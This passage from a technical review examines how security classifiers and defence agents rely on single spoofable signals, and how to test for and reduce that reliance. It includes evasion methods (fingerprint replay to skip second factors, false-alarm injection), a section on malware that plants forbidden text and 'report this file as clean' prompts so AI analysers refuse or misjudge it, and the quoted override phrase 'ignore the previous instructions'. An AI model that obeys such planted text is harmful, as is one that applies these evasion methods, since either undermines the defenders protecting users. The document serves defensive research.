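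The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific text Skylight used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed other manipulations. It based this partly on attacks against image recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded an Android malware classifier with working apps, which supports the center's view, although the classifier and file type were different.

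Cylance's detector used thousands of signals but still failed, because adding text to a file changed many of them at once. The published accounts describe tests by researchers and do not establish that criminals used the method against Cylance's customers.

### A copied browser gets past the login check

Some websites skip the second login factor when they recognise the user's device. They can recognise it by its browser fingerprint, a set of details such as the browser version, screen size, installed fonts and exactly how the device draws a test image. A phishing site, which imitates a real service to steal passwords, can collect these details from its visitors, as any website can.

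In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker who had stolen a user's password and browser fingerprint could avoid the second authentication factor. They used their own accounts on real services. The victim's device, a Mac laptop running Chrome, visited a test site that collected the same browser details as the target service. The attacker's device, a Windows laptop running Edge, then presented those details while logging in with the correct password. The attack succeeded if the service did not ask for a second factor.

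The researchers examined 300 popular sites that ran fingerprinting code and offered a second factor. Only 16 used fingerprints to remember devices, while the rest relied on cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser. The attack worked against 10 of the 16. Fourteen of the 16 asked for a second factor on an unfamiliar device, and the attack got past nine of them, including a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency trading service. The other two did not fit the main test because one only emailed users about new logins and the researchers tested the other with stolen cookies.

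Whether the attack succeeded depended on how the service treated the IP address:

| How the service treated the IP address | Services | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted any address in the user's city | 2 | 2 |
| Required a familiar address, but believed one stated in the request | 3 | 3 |
| Required a familiar address and could not be misled that way | 6 | 0 |

An attacker can get an address in the right city through a commercial relay service. In the third group, the attacker sent a request falsely labelled as coming from the victim's address through an intermediary, and the service accepted the label without checking it. The earlier finding that the IP address is harder to spoof than other login signals therefore holds only if the service reads the address from the connection itself and compares it closely with past logins.

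Only a small minority of the 300 services check fingerprints, but they include attractive targets. Two of the four banks and four of the eight tax-preparation sites in the sample used fingerprints to remember devices. The attack requires the right password and a victim who visits the phishing site from their usual device, so the fingerprint check still helps against an attacker who has only a leaked password.

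Lin and colleagues analysed the code of phishing sites to find out whether criminals were ready to do this. Among the sites aimed at one vulnerable bank, 74 of 330 in the most recent dataset (May 2020 to April 2021) collected every detail needed to get past the bank's check. Across all three datasets, which went back to 2018, the share was about 8%. The researchers could see what the sites collected but not whether anyone later used it to log in. Some sites may have gathered the details for another reason, such as hiding from security scanners.

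Market prices support the same conclusion. The security company Gen Digital (2023), which analysed 1.7 million phishing sites from December 2020 to August 2022, lists a price of $200 for stolen credentials with the matching fingerprint and $15 for credentials alone. Buyers evidently expect the fingerprint to be useful, but we can't tell from the prices how often it gets them into an account.

Six of the companies had replied to the researchers' warnings by publication. The bank confirmed the attack and was working on a fix. During six months of repeated tests, one tax service switched from fingerprints to cookies, but the researchers could not tell whether their warning was the reason.

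### Alarms on demand

Attackers can also fake evidence of an attack. In 2001, *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, by Patton, Yurcik and Doss, showed that an attacker could make the intrusion detector Snort raise almost any alarm they chose, a technique the paper called "squealing". For example, Snort's published rule for detecting NetBus, a remote-control program, checked for little more than a machine on the protected network accepting a connection on a particular port. Any packet that matched the rule set off the alarm, whether or not NetBus was present.

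Patton and colleagues built a tool that imitated almost all the attack signatures in Snort's rule files and could trigger several hundred different alarms. Another program, Stick, could imitate 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. Patton and colleagues considered Stick a crude way to overload a detector, and one that a competent administrator would recognise. They were more worried about a few well-chosen false alarms. An attacker could make one organisation appear to be attacking another, or plant enough false records to discredit the detector's logs as evidence. An attacker could also trigger the same alarm until the administrator marked it as harmless, and then use the same activity for a real attack.

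These uses are plausible, but the experiment showed only that Snort 1.6.3 would raise the false alarms. The researchers did not test how administrators would react, and they could not easily tell whether anyone was already exploiting the weakness. They also suggested that false data could distort detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like, but left that to separate experiments.

A forged source address could do more damage if the detector automatically blocked the apparent source of any traffic it flagged. An attacker could send suspicious packets that appeared to come from a customer or business partner, and the detector would block that party. This is credible because the squealing tests produced alarms without real attacks, but they did not include automatic blocking and are not evidence that such an attack has happened.

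Snort examined packets one at a time, so a single forged packet was enough to trigger a false alarm. Many network protocols begin with an exchange of messages in both directions, and someone who forges a source address normally doesn't receive the replies. A detector is therefore harder to fool with a forged address if it waits for a complete exchange before raising an alarm. Some protocols have no such exchange, and Patton and colleagues expected false alarms for those protocols to be harder to filter out.

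### A request that an AI analyst should refuse

Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code, and malware authors have begun to write text for those models to read. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine in 2026. The script downloaded and installed a program that the group uses to deliver more malware. It also contained a comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code, asking for help with building a nuclear weapon.

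AI companies train language models to refuse such requests. If a model treated the comment as a request from its user, it might refuse and stop before reaching the malicious part of the script. ESET, a security software company, classes this as a simple form of prompt injection. The attacker is exploiting a safety measure, since the trick works only if the model reliably refuses to discuss nuclear weapons.

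ESET infers the purpose from the comment itself, which has no function in the script. The inference is reasonable because the same group's recent attacks also checked for well-known analysis programs such as Wireshark. But ESET does not name any security product that the comment defeated or report that the target used a language model. The effect of a refusal would depend on the surrounding system. A system that allows any file the model has not judged would let the malware through. ESET recommends running further checks when the model gives no answer.

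Other malware authors have tried similar tricks. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes spyware that begins with fake instructions to an AI system and text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET also mentions a prompt instructing any model that read the file to report it as clean. Another malicious package repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit its text limit before reaching the harmful code. These examples show that attackers now expect defenders to use language models, but they do not show that the tricks work.

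### Which of these systems were learned?

Each of these attacks used a real file, login or packet, so they avoid the usual doubt about feature-space attacks, which is whether a real input could have the altered features. The attackers could also produce the misleading signal without changing what mattered. Mimikatz still stole passwords after someone added text from a game to it, and the Windows laptop in the login tests still belonged to the attacker. The attacks differ much more in whether a trained policy made the decision.

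Cylance is the only clearly learned system among them with a published failure rate. Microsoft's cloud classifiers are also learned and used LockerGoga's signature as an input, but Microsoft has not shown how much the signature affected their verdict. Malware signed by Fox Tempest faced a mixture of trained classifiers, written rules and human judgement, and the available evidence does not separate their effects.

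The login services keep their methods private. Their behaviour in the tests could equally well come from a trained risk score or a simple rule that compares stored details with new ones. People wrote Snort's rules, and Microsoft described the DigiCert false alarms as a fault in "alert logic", which suggests a written rule there too. GuardBreaker targets a learned behaviour, a language model's refusal, but its result is unknown. None of the cases involves a network defence agent trained by reinforcement learning.

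## Why do learned policies come to depend on one signal, and how can this be found out?

Cylance's neural network probably learned in training to treat text from a computer game as a sign that a file was harmless, without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Training adjusts a policy until its outputs match the labels in the training data, so the policy can come to depend on any signal that helps predict those labels, even one that has nothing to do with attacks. A signal that predicts the labels for an unrelated reason is called a shortcut. For instance, if all the attacks in a dataset came from one computer, that computer's address would identify them perfectly, but a policy that relied on the address would fail as soon as an attacker used a different machine.

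A policy could learn the shortcut along with better signals, and faking the shortcut would then do less damage. Research on neural networks helps explain why this often doesn't happen.

### Networks learn the simplest signal first

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest signal that works, even when others would work equally well. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how extreme it can be. One of its experiments used artificial data with 250 features, each of which was enough to separate the two classes. One feature was simple and the other 249 followed more complex patterns. The trained network used only the simple one. Randomising that feature reduced the network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) from 1.0, which is perfect, to 0.5, which is no better than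 guessing. Randomising the complex features made no difference, although the network was large enough to learn them.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and shows that small networks have it. A larger network may not avoid the problem. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that, early in training, the features a network detects cluster around a few directions, however many units it has. It also finds that the bias gets stronger later in training when the label depends on a combination of two signals. For example, a login might be suspicious if it comes from abroad while the user is at home, or from home while the user is abroad.

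More training data helps only under certain conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which has to cover both the rule and the cases the rule gets wrong. Suppose a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut, the shortcut fails on one example in 100, and each failure takes 10 bits to correct. After 10,000 examples, the shortcut's 100 failures take 1,000 bits to correct, so the two descriptions are equally long. Beyond that point, the perfect rule gives the shorter description. If the shortcut never fails in the training data, no amount of that data will favor the perfect rule. In tests on a partly artificial benchmark, real networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that limiting the data can sometimes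 help, by keeping a network from learning complicated but unreliable details of its surroundings.

### Why the other signals get so little weight

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. When the network is confidently right about an example, its loss and gradient for that example are close to zero. So once one signal has made the network confidently right about nearly every example, little gradient remains for learning the other signals. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

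A small example with two signals shows the arithmetic. Both signals always point to the right answer, but one is strong (2 for an attack, −2 for harmless activity) and the other is weak (0.5 and −0.5). The policy adds up the weighted signals and reports an attack if the total is above zero. Let *s* be this total, with its sign reversed for harmless examples so that a positive *s* always means a correct decision. A common loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is then

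loss = log(1 + e⁻ˢ)

and each update increases a signal's weight in proportion to

size of the signal × 1 / (1 + eˢ)

Both weights start at zero, so *s* is 0 and the fraction is 0.5. When *s* reaches 4, the fraction is 0.018, and every weight grows at less than 4% of its original rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, *s* reaches 4 within 150 updates, almost entirely because of the strong signal. After 1,000 updates, the strong signal adds about 5.7 to the score of an attack and the weak one adds 0.36. Without the strong signal, the weak one adds 3.1 after the same number of updates, so the strong signal reduces what the policy learns from the weak one by nearly 90%.

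An attacker who sets the strong signal to −2 during an attack lowers the score to about −5.3, so the policy classifies the attack as harmless with high confidence. The policy trained on the weak signal alone would still score the attack at 3.1.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general result for very wide networks that choose between two classes. Let *a*₁ be the strength of the stronger of two features, and *z*₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the learning of the two features is coupled, then

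d*z*₂ / d(*a*₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. A network with 500 hidden units was also trained to classify points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network learned to use only their horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not change this.

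Starvation can be useful if the dominant signal stays reliable, because it stops the network from fitting noise in the weaker signals. An attacker who can fake the dominant signal makes it unreliable.

This research used artificial data and images, and its theory covers networks trained by gradient descent. Decision trees, which are common in security, can also come to depend on one signal, but for a different reason. At each step, the training algorithm picks the signal and cut-off that best separate the classes, and it stops splitting a group once all its examples belong to one class. If one cut-off sorts all the training examples correctly, the tree never uses a second signal.

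### Four models that relied on one packet field

*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports the same shortcut in tree-based models and neural networks. The researchers trained two of each to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries many passwords against a server. They generated attacks and normal use from small computers across a university campus and described each connection with 84 features. All four models scored 1.0 on the campus data by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught. They scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on traffic between machines at three commercial cloud providers.

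All four models relied almost entirely on time to live (TTL), a number in each packet that each router lowers by one. The campus network had a flat structure, so packets from nearly all the computers producing harmless traffic had the same TTL. The models treated any other value as a sign of attack, and most of their mistakes in the cloud were false alarms. A sender chooses a packet's starting TTL, so an attacker who knew the rule could probably have imitated harmless traffic, although the researchers did not test this.

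They collected new data from a more varied set of computers, but the models switched to another shortcut, the server's initial TCP window size, which is the amount of data the server is ready to receive. It can change when a server is overloaded, but it should be only weakly related to whether a connection is malicious. The cloud scores were still only 0.61 to 0.78. For a third dataset, the researchers made the attack program open a new connection for each password and added more varied harmless traffic. The cloud scores then rose to between 0.92 and 0.95, while the campus scores fell slightly, to between 0.88 and 0.97.

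Doubling the original dataset without changing how it was collected left the cloud scores between 0.51 and 0.57. This fits Marty and colleagues' theory, because TTL would have separated the extra examples just as well. Deleting TTL from the original data worked better for some models, but one tree-based model still scored only 0.55. The repaired models had no obvious shortcuts left, but Beltiukov and colleagues do not claim to have found every shortcut.

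### Datasets that label the attacks by accident

Many security datasets come from test networks where researchers run the attacks themselves. This makes the labels accurate, but it also creates regularities that a real network would not have. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million connections from a network of internet-connected devices, covering seven kinds of attack. Excluding ARP spoofing, which diverts traffic between other machines through the attacker's, 99.50% of the attack connections came from a single address. The dataset's makers had also run different kinds of attack in separate periods, so the date alone was a strong clue to the label.

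Roy and Minu trained four models on different groups of signals and tested them on recording sessions that they had kept out of training. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic:

| Signals available to the model | LightGBM (trees) | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except timestamps | 88.36% | 89.11% | 88.66% | 89.86% |
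| The same, without host identifiers | 88.07% | 89.09% | 88.65% | 89.33% |
| Traffic behaviour only | 92.58% | 92.59% | 92.55% | 90.62% |
| Traffic behaviour and timestamps | 99.28% | 97.37% | 84.07% | 90.62% |

Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's score from 92.58% to 99.28%. Its decision trees can split the calendar into periods and apply different rules in each, so they can use the dates of attacks. The linear model's score did not change. It can only treat later dates as more or less indicative of an attack than earlier ones, which doesn't help when attacks are scattered over time. The neural network's score fell, mainly because its detection of denial-of-service attacks varied widely between runs.

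The test sessions came from the same test network and periods as the training sessions, so the timestamps improved the test score instead of exposing the problem. A real attack next month would fall outside those periods.

Removing the addresses and other host identifiers hardly affected performance, even though one address accounted for nearly all the attacks. LightGBM lost 0.29 points, far less than the standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. When port numbers and protocol details were also removed, the models improved by up to about 4 points, which was again less than the variation between runs.

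The result was different for DNS beaconing, in which an infected device sends regular queries that look like ordinary website lookups. Three of the models caught 27.78% of the beacons when given every feature except timestamps, but none when given only traffic behaviour. Roy and Minu attribute the loss to the missing attacker address, but this comparison also removed the ports and protocol details, so it does not isolate the effect of the address.

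Shared addresses had a much larger effect in *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that identify applications or malware from encrypted traffic. The researchers varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test data. Going from none to all raised accuracy by about 32 points for two models, but by only about 8 points when the researchers hid the addresses and other identifiers.

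They also compared a random split of the data with one that kept all connections started by the same machine on one side. The stricter split lowered the YaTC model's F1 score from 99.1% to 75.2% on a dataset of malicious and harmless traffic. On ISCXVPN, a dataset of ordinary applications used with and without a virtual private network, the score fell from 78.3% to 23.2%. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) audited ISCXVPN and found that, on average, 87% of the identifiers of individual connections occurred with only one application. A model could therefore do well by memorising which identifier belongs to which application.

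Text filters can learn shortcuts too. *InjecGuard* (2024) examined filters that try to detect prompt injection. Some had learned to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of attack, because many attacks contain phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". Two advanced filters flagged a harmless sentence that contained the word. Anyone who can add a common word like this to a document may therefore be able to get it blocked. Leaving the word out of a real attack wouldn't necessarily get it past the filters, because they may recognise attacks by other signs as well.

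### Learning one attacker's habits

A policy can also depend on how a particular attacker behaves. Beltiukov and colleagues tested their repaired models on the same type of attack carried out with a different program, Hydra instead of Patator. Average F1 fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Training on attacks from both programs raised it to about 0.93.

Reinforcement learning agents are especially prone to this problem because all their experience comes from a simulator, which often contains only one or two scripted attackers. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley et al., 2026) reviewed 66 papers that applied deep reinforcement learning to security, checking each for 11 methodological pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8. In 36 papers, the researchers had not fully accounted for how security problems change over time, most often because they assumed that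 other actors, such as the attacker, behave in a fixed way. In 40, they had not fully accounted for the difference between the state of the environment and what the agent observes.

McFadden and colleagues showed what a fixed attacker can do to an agent's training with MiniCAGE, a version of the second CAGE challenge. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the critical server. The other, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way. The best possible score is zero:

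| Defender trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Score against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained only against B-line did well against it but very badly against Meander. A defender trained against both attackers avoided the worst results, but did worse against each attacker than the defender trained only against that one. Against a mixture of the two, it did barely better than the defender trained only against B-line.

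The agents had also learned the order of play. In the standard version, the defender moves before the attacker in each step. A defender trained that way scored −17.2, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the defender moved first.

These results show that the policies depend on an opponent's habits and on a detail of the simulator, but they don't show that a policy depends on a single feature. Switching from B-line to Meander changes many readings at once, as well as the best response to them. To find out whether one reading controls the agent, a tester would have to keep the attacker the same and change only that reading.

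### Tests that can reveal the dependence

Testing can start before anyone trains a policy. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each packet field reveals about the label in 19 traffic datasets, correcting for chance matches. A person then has to judge whether each high-scoring field has a legitimate connection to the label. It helps to check whether the field changes with network conditions. When the same applications ran on a fast and a slow network, the TCP window size, the second shortcut in netUnicorn, varied far more than packet length.

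This kind of screening shows which shortcuts are available, but not which ones a policy uses. When Wang and colleagues set the packets' sequence and acknowledgement numbers to zero in one dataset, a neural network's accuracy fell from 96% to 86%, while a decision tree's fell by only about 1 point. Screening fields one at a time can also miss signals that are informative only in combination, such as the user's location and the login's origin in the earlier example.

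The tests for a trained policy measure different things, so they can disagree:

| Test | What the tester does | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes the signal and trains a new policy | Whether other signals can replace it |
| Shuffling | Mixes up the signal's values between examples | How much average performance depends on it |
| Forcing a value | Sets the signal to what an attacker would choose | How many decisions one fake can change |
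| Attribution | Divides a decision's score among the signals | Which signals influenced that decision |
| Surrogate tree | Trains a small decision tree to imitate the policy | The main rules the policy appears to follow |
| Smallest-change search | Looks for the fewest changes that flip a decision | How much an attacker has to fake |

Retraining a policy without a signal can make the original policy look safe even if it depends on that signal. In one of the datasets that Yu and colleagues used, the destination address was among the five most important fields in two-thirds of their rankings. Yet a classifier that they retrained without it did just as well, probably because other fields carried much of the same information. The original classifier could still have relied heavily on the address, and it is the one an attacker would face. Roy and Minu also retrained their models on the devices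 dataset after removing the host identifiers. Performance fell only slightly, which shows that the models could do without the identifiers, but the original models may still have relied on them.

Testers can avoid retraining by zeroing the signal in the test data only, but a model may then score lower simply because the input is unfamiliar. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the IP addresses this way, YaTC and another model lost 11 to 13 points. Nearly all of the loss disappeared when they trained the models on zeroed addresses too, so much of it may have come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A third model, ET-BERT, remained 47.1 points below its original score on one dataset even after such training.

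**Shuffling** keeps each value realistic and works well when a dependence is extreme, as the experiment with 250 features showed. But its result is an average, which can hide missed attacks. Suppose 1% of machines are compromised and the policy relies almost entirely on alerts, like policy A earlier. Shuffling the alerts gives nearly every compromised machine a harmless machine's reading, so the policy misses 99% of compromised machines. Overall accuracy still falls only from 100% to about 98%, because most machines are harmless and still get a harmless machine's reading. Testers therefore need to count missed attacks and false alarms separately.

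**Forcing a signal to a chosen value** comes closest to what an attacker does. The tester sets the signal to a harmless value in real attacks to measure evasion, and to a suspicious value in harmless cases to measure provocation. The share of decisions that change directly measures how much the policy depends on that signal. For text filters, the test is easy to run on real inputs. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes harmless requests, written by a language model, that contain trigger words known to cause false alarms. With network data, forcing one number can produce a combination that no real connection would have. The test can also miss attacks in which one action changes several signals, as the text added to Mimikatz did.

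*A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) presents a tool that lets a user pause a simulated attack at any step. It displays the defender's estimate of whether an attack is under way next to the probability that the defender will act. The user can check whether the policy acts once the estimate passes a threshold, and which events raise the estimate.

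In Hammar and Stadler's demonstration, a port scan, which probes a machine for open services, caused a spike in the readings and very probably a defensive action. A ping scan, which only checks which machines respond, left the readings unchanged, and the defender missed it. After a long quiet period, the defender also mistook ordinary client traffic for an attack. An intruder could use port scans to provoke the defender and ping scans to evade it. However, the tool only reveals what its user thinks to try, and Hammar and Stadler do not report how often each mistake occurs.

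Logs of an agent's actions can reveal weaknesses that its score does not. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recorded the true state of each machine before and after every action by two leading agents from the second CAGE challenge. About 56% of the winning agent's actions were attempts to remove an intruder. Removal works only on a machine where the intruder has ordinary user access, and just 0.26% of the agent's actions were removals on such a machine. Most of the removals therefore achieved nothing, and the agent mostly used them as a default when it had nothing to respond to. The logs do not show which reading led the agent to choose removal.

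**Attribution scores** explain individual decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP estimates how much each signal adds to the output, averaged over different combinations of the other signals. Beltiukov and colleagues applied both to 100 connections, and TTL ranked as the most important feature every time. They considered this consistent with a shortcut but not proof of one, since the other signals can be enough for the right decision even when one signal ranks first.

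Conversely, Policy B in the earlier example gives all four signals equal credit, yet suppressing one still hid the quieter intruder, whose score was only slightly above the threshold. Attributions show how a policy arrived at a score, but a tester also needs to know how far that score is from the threshold.

**A surrogate tree** describes the whole policy with a small decision tree trained to reproduce its outputs. Beltiukov and colleagues built such trees with a tool called Trustee. For all four of their original models, the tree first tested whether the TTL was 63 or less, which made the shortcut obvious. But a small tree leaves out rules that matter in only a few cases, and an attacker may need only one of those. It is also trained only on the model's outputs for the tester's data, so it may be wrong about inputs unlike that data. And one dominant shortcut can hide another. Window size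 became the tree's first test only after the researchers collected data in which TTL no longer separated the classes.

**Searching for the smallest set of changes** that flips a decision directly measures how much an attacker must change. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on classifiers that used the features of DREBIN, an Android malware detector. They only allowed changes that added features, such as unused permissions. For one malicious app, evading a standard classifier took at least 31 added features, and evading one designed to spread its weights more evenly took at least 39.

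Such a search can overestimate the attacker's work, because a better method might find a smaller set of changes. For the same reason, failing to find a successful change doesn't prove that none exists. The search can also underestimate the work if the changes are impossible to make in a real app. Melis and colleagues point out that a defender could cancel some of the added features by ignoring code that never runs.

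They then tested whether attributions, which take far less computation than a full attack, could predict its outcome. One of their measures of evenness divides the average size of the attributions by the largest. It equals 1 if all signals contribute equally and approaches 0 if one signal dominates a large set. It would be 0.28 for the weights of policy A and 1 for those of policy B. Across five classifiers and two collections of apps, more even attributions were associated with greater robustness to sparse attacks.

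This held for two methods that take the app's features into account, Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient, which measures only how sensitive the score is to each feature, did not reliably indicate robustness. The evidence covers one type of malware detector and attacks that add features, and Melis and colleagues changed feature tables, not working apps. Evenly spread attributions are also weak evidence of robustness to dense attacks, since policy B's equal weights gave it no advantage when all four readings shifted together.

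## Which design choices make a policy use the whole state?

An attacker can easily control a policy that receives hundreds of signals if one signal has enough influence. For a policy that adds up weighted signals, designers can quickly calculate the minimum number of signals an attacker must fake, and limiting the weights can raise that minimum. Neural networks and reinforcement learning agents have no equally simple formula. Designers can train them with signals missing, against varied attackers or with different rewards, but the main experiments on these methods did not use deliberately false readings.

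### The fewest signals an attacker must fake

Suppose every signal runs from 0 to 1, and let the decision margin be the distance between the honest score and the threshold. Faking one signal moves the score by at most the size of that signal's weight, because the signal itself can move by at most 1. Faking *k* signals moves the score by at most *k* times the largest weight. To reach the threshold, the attacker therefore needs

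number of faked signals ≥ decision margin / largest weight

In the earlier four-signal example, the compromised machine scores 0.80 under both policies, which is 0.30 above the threshold. Policy A's largest weight is 0.90, and 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33, so one fake signal may be enough. Policy B's largest weight is 0.25, and 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2, so the attacker needs at least two. The harmless machine is 0.40 below the threshold, so the same ratios are 0.44 for A and 1.6 for B, and the minimum is again one fake for A and two for B. But the quieter intruder's machine scores 0.60, only 0.10 above the threshold under policy B, so the minimum for B drops to one.

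The bound is a minimum. An attacker may need more fakes, because a signal that already reads 0.1 can't fall by a full point.

The earlier evenness measure, which is 0.28 for policy A's weights and 1 for policy B's, has the formula

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d ‖w‖∞)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, ‖w‖∞ is the largest of them and *d* is the number of signals. If the sizes of the weights add up to 1, the largest weight is 1 / (*d* × E), and the bound becomes

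number of faked signals ≥ decision margin × d × E

Extra signals therefore help only if the policy gives them significant weight. With a hundred equally weighted signals and a margin of 0.30, an attacker would have to fake at least 30 signals. That could take fewer than 30 actions, because one action can change many signals, as it did with Cylance.

### Putting a limit on each weight

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, used this reasoning to redesign DREBIN, the Android malware detector. DREBIN is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that adds up weighted features and is trained to keep the two classes well apart. Its features record whether an app contains particular permissions, function calls, network addresses and so on. The researchers' version, Sec-SVM, chooses the weights that minimise

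½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

subject to a lower and an upper limit on every weight *w*ₖ. The first sum discourages large weights. In the second, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the score of app *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for malware and −1 for a harmless app, so the sum penalises apps that are on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it. The constant C sets the balance between the two. The standard SVM minimises the same quantity without the limits. Once a weight reaches its limit, training can reduce the remaining errors only by using other features, which counteracts the tendency of one strong signal to crowd out the rest.

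The researchers chose the limits during validation by combining ordinary accuracy with accuracy under simulated attack. They tested the classifiers on a collection of about 127,000 apps, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Against an attacker who knew the trained weights, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two features were changed, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. Sec-SVM's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the standard SVM, so one change could move its score about a fifth as far. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware.

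Melis and colleagues later tested Sec-SVM on the same collection and a newer one. Evading it took more than 20 added features on average, and its detection rate without an attack was again slightly lower than the other classifiers'.

Sec-SVM also pushed the attacker towards harder changes. It gave features typical of harmless apps smaller weights than features typical of malware, so adding harmless-looking features did little to help the attacker. The simulated attack mostly removed features instead. In a real app, that means hiding function calls, for example by encrypting them, without breaking the program.

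A simpler way to spread the weights is to average many classifiers. Demontis and colleagues trained 50 SVMs, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their weights. Without an attack, this combination detected the most malware (over 96%), but its largest weight was still about 1 and it was easier to evade than Sec-SVM. Averaging works by making the classifiers rely on different features, so if they all learn the same shortcut, the average has the same weakness. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that an ensemble gave little or no extra robustness.

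These results measure resistance to manipulated features, so they are more relevant to spoofing than most of the evidence on other design choices. But the targeted attacks edited rows of features, not working apps. The researchers also tested real apps altered with DexGuard, a commercial tool that disguises code, and every classifier still detected at least 90% of the malware. DexGuard wasn't aimed at any of the classifiers, so this is little evidence of how well they would resist an attacker who targeted them.

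No choice of weights can fully protect a classifier against mimicry, in which an attacker makes a malicious app's features resemble those of harmless apps. With few changes, mimicry worked less well than an attack based on the exact weights. After many changes, the two kinds of app had nearly identical features, and no classifier can separate apps whose features are identical.

### Resistance to sparse attacks can weaken resistance to dense ones

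Equal weights make it harder to control a policy through a few signals, but they can make it more vulnerable to small changes in all of them. The earlier example with one strong and one weak signal shows why. During an attack the strong signal reads 2 and the weak one 0.5, and the policy reports an attack if the weighted total is above zero. The table gives the smallest manipulation that brings the total down to zero, measured in three ways:

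| Weights (strong, weak) | Total change, summed over both signals | Straight-line distance | Equal shift in both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.50 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.13 | 2.06 | 1.70 |
| 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In a sparse attack, an attacker with a limit on the total change does best by concentrating it on the signal with the largest weight. Equal weights resist this best but do worst against an equal shift to all signals. They give the weak signal as much influence as the strong one, even though a shift of just over 0.5 is enough to reverse the weak signal. Ignoring the weak signal protects best against an equal shift but worst against a sparse attack. Policy B avoided this trade-off because its four signals were equally informative.

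Demontis, Russu and colleagues explain the general rule in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). Earlier work had proved that, under mild conditions, penalising large weights is equivalent to training against the worst manipulation within a matching limit. Penalising the single largest weight matches a limit on total change, as in the first row. Penalising the weights' overall length, as the standard SVM does, matches a limit on straight-line distance, as in the second. Penalising the sum of the weights' sizes matches a limit on the change to each signal, as in the third.

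The researchers tested this on spam, using 200 words as features, and on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. The attacker knew the classifier and changed as few words or keywords as possible. The SVM that penalised its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly in both tests, which supports the prediction about sparse attacks.

The evidence on dense attacks is much weaker because it comes from one image of a handwritten 9, altered to make the classifier label it an 8. The standard SVM resisted the dense version of this attack better than the SVM trained with a penalty on its largest weight. The theory predicts this result, but a single image can't show how large the difference would be for network traffic or malware.

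The PDF test also showed that the evenness measure, E, can mislead, because one classifier was more secure than the standard SVM despite a lower E. The attacker in this test could add keywords but not remove them, whereas E treats all weights alike, including those the attacker could exploit only by removing keywords. Evenness was also a poor guide to security in research on selecting features with an attacker in mind.

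Spreading weight evenly also has a practical drawback, because the policy has to collect and process every signal. Demontis, Russu and colleagues proposed a compromise that penalises both the largest weight and the sum of the weights' sizes. This sets some weights to zero, and it reduced security against the sparse attacks only slightly. Using fewer signals could help a login check or an agent on a small device.

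### Training with signals deleted

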